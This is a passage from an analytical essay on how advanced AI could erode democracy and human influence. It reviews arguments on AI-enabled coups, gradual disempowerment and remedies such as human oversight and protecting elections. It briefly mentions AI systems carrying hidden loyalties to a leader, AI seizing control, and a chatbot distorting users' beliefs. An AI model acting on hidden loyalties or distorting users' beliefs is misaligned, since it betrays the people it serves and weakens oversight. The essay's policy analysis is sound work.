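| Accepting democracy | 10 | 30 |
| Using force | 15 | 2 |
| Cheaper choice | Democracy | Force |

Garfinkel also points out that nearly all states were dictatorships for about 5,000 years and that democracy has been common for only about two centuries. He estimates a roughly 80% chance that, if people and states still exist in a thousand years, a substantially smaller share of people will live in democracies than do today. In *Tearing at the Seams*, Moritz von Knebel (2026) likewise argues that modern democracy depended on unusual conditions that may not last. But most of that history is of poor farming societies, which are not obviously a good guide to a very rich, automated one.

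The threat of revolt doesn't explain every democracy either. Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman (2012) studied the countries that became democratic between 1980 and 2000 and found conflict over distribution in just over half. In other cases, foreign pressure or splits within the elite mattered more. Automation might leave some of these causes in place.

### The power to disrupt

Trammell and Patel reply that power can come from being "sufficient for destruction" as well as from being necessary for production. People whose work nobody needs could still do a lot of damage, and AI might enable them to do more. Trammell and Patel also compare keeping power widely shared to keeping fit. When office jobs replaced the physical work that had kept people fit, they could go to the gym instead. Societies might likewise find a deliberate way to keep power widely shared once work no longer does this.

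People can force a concession from a government without a general strike, as France's *gilets jaunes* protesters, many of them pensioners, did in 2018. They blocked roads and roundabouts, mostly at weekends, and within weeks the government dropped a planned rise in fuel tax. But the government needed human police to contain them. The Princeton political scientist Carles Boix expects AI to strengthen states' ability to monitor and repress people, which would make such protests easier to stop.

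Threatening greater destruction is a bad substitute for striking. A strike works only if many people join it, so it gives power to causes with wide support. One person who can do enormous damage has power without anyone's support, and most people would want the government to stop that person. Drago and Laine expect this danger to make governments concentrate control over AI. The destructive capacity that Trammell and Patel hope will protect citizens could therefore give rulers a popular excuse to take power from citizens.

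Trammell and Patel's earlier point, that redistribution gets easier once people no longer need to be rewarded for working, is stronger. They add that people see inherited wealth as less deserved than earnings, so a government could tax it heavily without making other personal rights seem less secure. But this argument holds only as long as democracy lasts, and Garfinkel sees the same ease of redistribution as a reason for owners to resist democracy. Which effect is larger probably depends on how much voters ask for. In a vastly richer economy, owners might barely notice the cost of giving everyone a comfortable income, but they would have more reason to resist democracy if voters wanted to break up their companies.

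### Neglect and seizure

The intelligence curse mostly involves governments slowly neglecting their citizens, which can happen without anyone breaking the law. Governments spend a little less on schools each year, companies gain more influence over policy, and ministers listen less to voters. Voters can see this happening and may still be able to change it at the next election.

A small group could also seize power suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought warn that AI systems could replace the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup needs, and that the replacements might be loyal to one leader. Someone might also build hidden loyalties into systems that other people trust, or a few people might get sole access to the most powerful AI.

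At present, anyone planning a coup has to rely on many people. Suppose a plot needs 100 people and each has a 2 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody exposes it is about 13 per cent. If AI cut the number of people needed to five, that chance would rise to about 90 per cent.

Soldiers can also refuse orders once a coup has begun. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners planned an assault on the Russian parliament building, but commanders balked and the coup collapsed within three days. Such refusals have never been a reliable protection. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The government jailed him and sent other units, which opened fire.

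Automated forces that obeyed whoever controlled them would remove even this unreliable check. But engineers could design them to refuse illegal orders, perhaps more consistently than frightened young conscripts do. Davidson and his colleagues recommend such rules, along with independent checks for hidden loyalties and shared access to powerful systems. Somebody would still have to decide which orders were illegal, and anyone able to retrain the machines could remove the restriction. It would be safer if several institutions had to approve a change, so that a president couldn't make it alone.

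The two dangers are connected, because a government might automate its army only to save money or lives, with no plan to seize power. A later leader could then exploit an army that no longer had anyone who might refuse orders.

### Whether a vote lasts without leverage

Pensioners have little economic leverage, since most can't strike, but they do well in many democracies. Since 2011 Britain has generally raised its state pension by the highest of earnings growth, inflation or 2.5 per cent. In 2024 a new government took a winter heating payment away from about 10 million pensioners. It gave the payment back to most of them the following year, after bad local election results. In the United States, President George W. Bush tried in 2005 to move part of Social Security, the public pension, into private accounts. Congress never voted on the plan, although his party controlled both chambers.

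Public pensions can also motivate recipients to defend them. Andrea Campbell found in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that Social Security made older Americans more active in politics, especially those on low incomes, by giving them a reason to vote and the means to take part. A regular income from AI profits might do the same for people without jobs.

Other people without work have done worse than pensioners. Britain froze most working-age benefits for four years from 2016, while pensions kept rising. Unemployed people could also vote, but they were less likely to do so and got less sympathy. Voting does more for groups that are numerous, organised and popular.

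Pensioners also have the support of workers, whom governments still need. Workers have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and most people think pensioners earned their pensions. Carvalho argues that industrial countries created pensions and the rest of the welfare state to prevent socialist revolutions. The benefits outlasted that threat, which suggests that institutions can survive after the original reason for them is gone, but they did so in countries whose governments still needed most adults to work.

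Workers have also defended elections. In 2000 the Serbian leader Slobodan Milošević refused to accept that he had lost an election. Miners at Kolubara, whose coal generated much of the country's electricity, went on strike, huge crowds filled Belgrade, and many police officers stood aside. He resigned within two weeks of the vote. If all the voters had been pensioners, with no work to withhold, and the police had been machines, he might have stayed in power.

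Unlike pensioners, who are a minority of voters, people without jobs would be almost the whole electorate, so no party could win without them. Their vote could remain powerful for a long time if courts, officials and automated forces all acted on election results. Voters would be wise to have that duty written into law and built into the machines while the government still depends on human soldiers and taxpayers.

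The translator could then still have a real role as a citizen, even if nobody needed her work. Most people are in a weaker position, because only about 13 per cent live in a liberal democracy, by Laine's count. Someone living under a dictator has no free vote to rely on when the government stops needing her. She might also find it harder to leave, because countries admit many migrants for the work they do.

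## Losses in the economy, culture and the state reinforce one another

In the scenarios so far, people who lost one thing to AI could usually use another to recover some of it. For example, the translator who lost her wage could vote for a benefit. Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that such remedies could all fail together. In their scenario, no single loss is decisive, but each makes the others worse until people can no longer reverse any of them.

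### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well today, though nothing guarantees it. People keep them that way explicitly, through choices such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because institutions can't run without human work and thought. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. Where institutions already reward something harmful, AI may also pursue the reward more effectively than people do, as a casino might if it used AI to find more gambling addicts. The economy, culture and the state affect one another, so trouble in one spreads. If all three drift far enough from serving people, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and may not be able to keep themselves alive. Kulveit and colleagues consider this an existential catastrophe, even if no AI system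 ever tries to seize power.

They use coffee as an example. People like it and pay for it, so businesses supply it, which is explicit alignment. Those businesses also need people to grow, roast and serve the coffee, so they have to offer wages and conditions that workers will accept, even if no customer asks them to. This implicit alignment is easy to overlook because no large economy has ever been without it. If robots did all the work, the businesses would still serve anyone who could pay, but they would have no reason to care about their former staff, many of whom could no longer afford the coffee.

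Institutions may not serve people as well today as the argument assumes. The Effective Altruism Forum post *preconditions of gradual disempowerment* objects that the theory relies on existing institutions correcting their mistakes, and that everything after the opening claim needs another look if they don't. In Belarus in 2020, for example, huge crowds protested against a rigged election and workers at several state factories went on strike. Alexander Lukashenko stayed in power with Russian support, even though his government needed those workers. If being needed protects people less than Kulveit and colleagues suppose, people also have less to lose when AI replaces them.

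### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe outcome for each system.

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer but decide less and less of what the economy does | People can't afford basic necessities |
| Culture | People enjoy what AI makes but have little influence on how culture changes | Ideas that harm people spread because AI systems keep passing them on |
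| State | People receive good services from a government they can't follow or influence | The government neglects people or treats them as a threat |

As with a shrinking share of ownership, people might not object to the milder outcome while they were getting richer.

Losing influence for a while is much less serious than losing it for good. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) define permanent disempowerment as losing both meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and any realistic way to restore it, even if people remain alive and prosperous. They stress that delegating to AI doesn't by itself meet this definition. A finance ministry that lets AI draft its budget can take the job back if its officials still know how to write a budget and the law allows it.

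### One loop, link by link

In 2024 the American government required health providers that receive federal money to have a qualified human check machine translations of critical texts. Suppose translation agencies replace most of their translators with AI. They and their AI suppliers share the savings and spend some on lobbying against the rule and advertising against it as red tape. The translators' association has lost most of its members, so it can't afford much of a campaign in reply. The government drops the rule, hospitals stop paying for human checks, and the agencies dismiss the translators they had kept.

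Researchers have found some evidence that firms are replacing workers with AI. Employment among young people in jobs exposed to AI has fallen behind that of their peers, though AI may not explain the whole gap.

The AI industry also spends money on politics. In August 2025, backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched a campaign group called Leading the Future with more than $100 million. It supports candidates who favour light regulation of AI. Any effect of this money on laws is an inference, since donors often pick politicians who already agree with them. AI companies also disagree about regulation. In 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that wants more of it.

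Laws can speed up the replacement of workers. Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at over 25 per cent but equipment and software at only about 5 per cent. A firm can therefore save money by replacing a worker with a machine that does the job no better. But those tax rules are older than today's AI companies, so they are not evidence that anyone used money from AI to change the law.

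The influence of AI on public opinion is mostly inferred. *Memetic Capture* (2026) treats culture as the start of the spiral, because it gives people the values they use to govern the economy and the state. As evidence, it claims that recommendation algorithms on social media have already radicalised politics and shifted elections. But when Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave thousands of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed instead of an algorithmic one around the 2020 American election, they found no significant change in polarisation after three months. Three months may have been too short, and everyone else still had the usual feed, but the result is a reason to doubt that the effect is large and already proven.

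The complete loop is conjecture. Nobody has shown that firms used money saved by replacing workers to secure a law or change public opinion, and that this led firms to replace more workers.

### How strong the feedback has to be

Even if losses in the economy, culture and the state all cause one another, they could still stop. Suppose people first lose 4 per cent of their influence to AI, and each loss causes another in the next round.

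| Size of each further loss | What happens in the end |
|---|---|
| Half the previous one | People lose 8% in total |
| Four fifths of the previous one | People lose 20% in total |
| A tenth larger than the previous one | People lose everything within 14 rounds |

The outcome depends heavily on whether each loss causes a smaller or a larger one, though influence isn't really a single quantity and nobody has measured how large the further losses would be. Kulveit and colleagues need to show more than that the economy, culture and the state affect one another, because that is true in every row of the table.

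Resistance would reduce further losses. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises the scenario for including only feedback that makes things worse. He expects people to interpret their situation, organise and fight back, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a society "sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition". Some opposition has already appeared. Over 500 mathematicians have promised not to use AI in their research, and Texas has paused grid approvals. Kulveit and colleagues propose ways to resist, so they don't think resistance is impossible, but Jedlička is right that they pay too little attention to conflict.

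Jedlička also argues that people respond to what they expect as much as to what has happened. A sound bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would soon read scans better. Hospitals kept training them, but if they had taken his advice, they might now have too few radiologists and have to rely on AI whether or not it was good enough. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a sudden break in society caused by the anticipation of very powerful AI.

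Expectations would have sped up the loss of human influence in the radiology example, but may have slowed it in Texas. Jedlička thinks these mechanisms make the gradual scenarios unlikely. But they can work in either direction and he doesn't estimate their strength, so they mostly show that the outcome is hard to predict.

### Why obedient AI might not be enough

Much AI safety research aims to make each system do what its user or developer wants. Kulveit and colleagues think this wouldn't prevent gradual disempowerment, because even if every system follows its instructions, the combined result can be one that nobody wanted.

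CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the problem with an imaginary hammer company. Its chief executive likes her staff and has known their families for years. Then a competitor buys robots that make hammers faster and more cheaply. Most customers want the cheapest hammer, so she must replace her staff with robots or close. If every company in town faces the same choice, the town loses its jobs, even though every robot did what its owner asked.

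An obedient AI could also take a risk that its owner had chosen. Suppose a company's AI offers to build a more powerful successor, which would keep the company ahead of its rivals but has only a 90 per cent chance of being equally loyal. A company afraid of losing might well accept. If it accepted ten such upgrades, the chance that all ten were loyal would be about 35 per cent.

In *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, a February 2025 post, Kulveit writes that alignment researchers often tell him future AI will either solve gradual disempowerment or already have doomed everyone. He responds by asking whose AI it will be. The most capable systems will probably come from a powerful company or government, and weaker AI will already have changed what that institution wants and how much it needs people. An individual therefore can't assume such a system will represent her interests.

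Kulveit allows that better thinking may solve this problem too. Loyal AI systems could, for example, warn all the hammer makers where they were heading and help them negotiate a limit. But the companies would still have to want a limit, and competition law might forbid it. He also accepts that his scenario matters most if AI doesn't quickly seize control first.

### Owners, consumers and people who don't produce

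Critics often reply that humans will still own the companies and can change course if they dislike the results. A commenter on Kulveit's post doubts that any powerful society will give AI systems strong property rights before it trusts them, and so expects the profits to go to human owners. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that it is hard to see how the leaders of states and top AI companies could lose power unless their AI systems were misaligned.

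Owners may have less control than this suggests, for the reason Millidge gave about managers who know more than their shareholders. But shareholders already collect profits from businesses they don't understand, so ignorance alone doesn't explain how they would all become poor.

I think the objection refutes the claim that every human would lose power. But it is little comfort to anyone except the handful of owners who would keep it, because the translator would be about as powerless under them as if no human held power. Another commenter suspects that even the winners would lose something, because the competition would leave them caring about little except growth.

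Consumers might also protect culture by choosing what they watch and read. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that AI may exploit people's weaknesses, but predicts that the victims will do visibly badly and lose status, while others copy the people who are flourishing. Something like this happened with smoking. About 42 per cent of American adults smoked in 1965, and about 11 per cent do now. But the change took decades, and governments helped with taxes, warnings and advertising bans. The argument also assumes that people still have money to influence what companies make, and they might not if wages collapsed.

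Another objection is that modern states already support many people who produce nothing. But pensioners, for instance, rely partly on workers whom governments still need, and Kulveit worries about what happens when governments need hardly anybody. Commenters on his post add that governments have sometimes sterilised or murdered people they considered a burden.

He compares the usual replies to a shell game, in which the pea is always under a different shell. When he says that people will lose their wages, people reply that the state will redistribute wealth. When he says that the state may stop needing people, they reply that culture and democratic institutions will restrain it. When he says that culture may change too, they suggest an economic or political remedy. Each reply is reasonable by itself but relies on a system that AI may also be weakening.

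Suppose the economy, culture and the state each have a 20 per cent chance of failing to protect people. If the failures are independent, all three fail in 0.8 per cent of cases. If a shared cause always makes them fail together, all three fail in 20 per cent. Kulveit identifies a plausible shared cause, which is that AI could replace the human work and thought all three now depend on. But he hasn't shown how strongly their failures would be correlated. Protections can also outlast the conditions that produced them, as pensions have outlasted the threat of revolution that helped to create them.

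Kulveit also describes a "flinch", in which clever people follow his argument and then turn to a more familiar AI risk. Several commenters offered the simpler explanation that people hear a short version of the argument and don't find it convincing. One commenter asked for detailed examples of how a state or a democracy might look after five years of cheap AI thinking. The request is fair because the paper argues mostly from general mechanisms, and it is hard to say which events would prove it wrong.

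### Attempts to measure disempowerment

Better measurements would help to settle this. Kulveit and colleagues suggest different measures for each system. For the economy, they would track AI's share of national income separately from the shares going to labour and ordinary capital. For culture, they would track how much of what people read and watch comes from AI. For the state, they would assess how far AI takes part in making laws and whether people can understand those laws without its help. With these figures for one country over many years, researchers could check whether losses in one system tend to come before losses in another.

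Most work so far measures something narrower. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) collects figures on AI investment, adoption by firms, robots, energy demand and the movement of workers between jobs. It doesn't cover social approval or political power, or estimate what AI caused.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026), which shares two authors with *Gradual Disempowerment*, examines 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude for signs that it might distort individual users' beliefs, values or actions. The researchers found severe cases in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations, with higher rates when people discussed personal matters such as relationships. They couldn't see what most users did afterwards and didn't measure anyone's money, standing or political power. They connect their findings to the larger scenario through competition. They expect that before AI competes with people directly,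 teams of people and AI will outcompete people working alone, even if the teams' work reflects human values less well.

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models a person who takes advice from an AI. The model captures how much the advice changes what she does and how much it reduces what she can guarantee for herself. It leaves out changes in what she wants, which are central to the worry about culture.

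*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) represents an institution's capacity to question and change what AI recommends as a single number. This capacity shrinks by up to 8 per cent a year as the institution delegates decisions, and by another 9 per cent if its staff don't use their skills. At the maximum combined rate, it halves in less than four years. In the simulations, institutions pass the point of no return after about 18 years, or about 25 with ordinary safeguards.

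These figures aren't forecasts. The model's main equation has no term for hiring or retraining, so capacity can fall but never recover. Sahoo supports his rate of decay partly with a 2009 article called *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*, which is weak evidence for how fast a ministry loses its expertise. A single number also can't show whether people lost money, approval or political power first.

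Researchers don't yet agree on what they are trying to measure. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls for a formal framework that clearly defines gradual disempowerment, at least for military AI. It warns that people may not notice small losses of control until they have given up their authority.

### Weakening the links

Kulveit and colleagues propose limiting AI's influence by requiring human oversight of critical decisions, restricting what AI systems can own, and taxing AI revenue to support people and keep them involved in important work. To strengthen human influence, they propose faster and more representative democratic procedures, and AI delegates that argue faithfully for individuals. They also want more research on how to align whole societies of people and AI systems. Most of these measures require money or time, so a country that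 adopted them on its own might fall behind others.

Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that developers and employers should build in "strategic friction", points where a person must take part. The medical translation rule does this. It costs hospitals money but keeps some translators in practice, so somebody can still spot a mistake in a patient's prescription. Sahoo would cut the connections between systems more directly, by restricting companies' political speech and protecting the budgets of institutions that work on long-term problems.

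In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with most of the diagnosis, but all the solutions he knows of seem horrible to him. He may be asking for more than people need, because a measure can help without stopping every loss. In the earlier table, cutting each further loss from 110 to 80 per cent of the previous one would let people keep four fifths of their influence instead of losing it all. Measures that protect elections probably deserve priority, since voters who can still change the government can elect one that will adopt the other measures.
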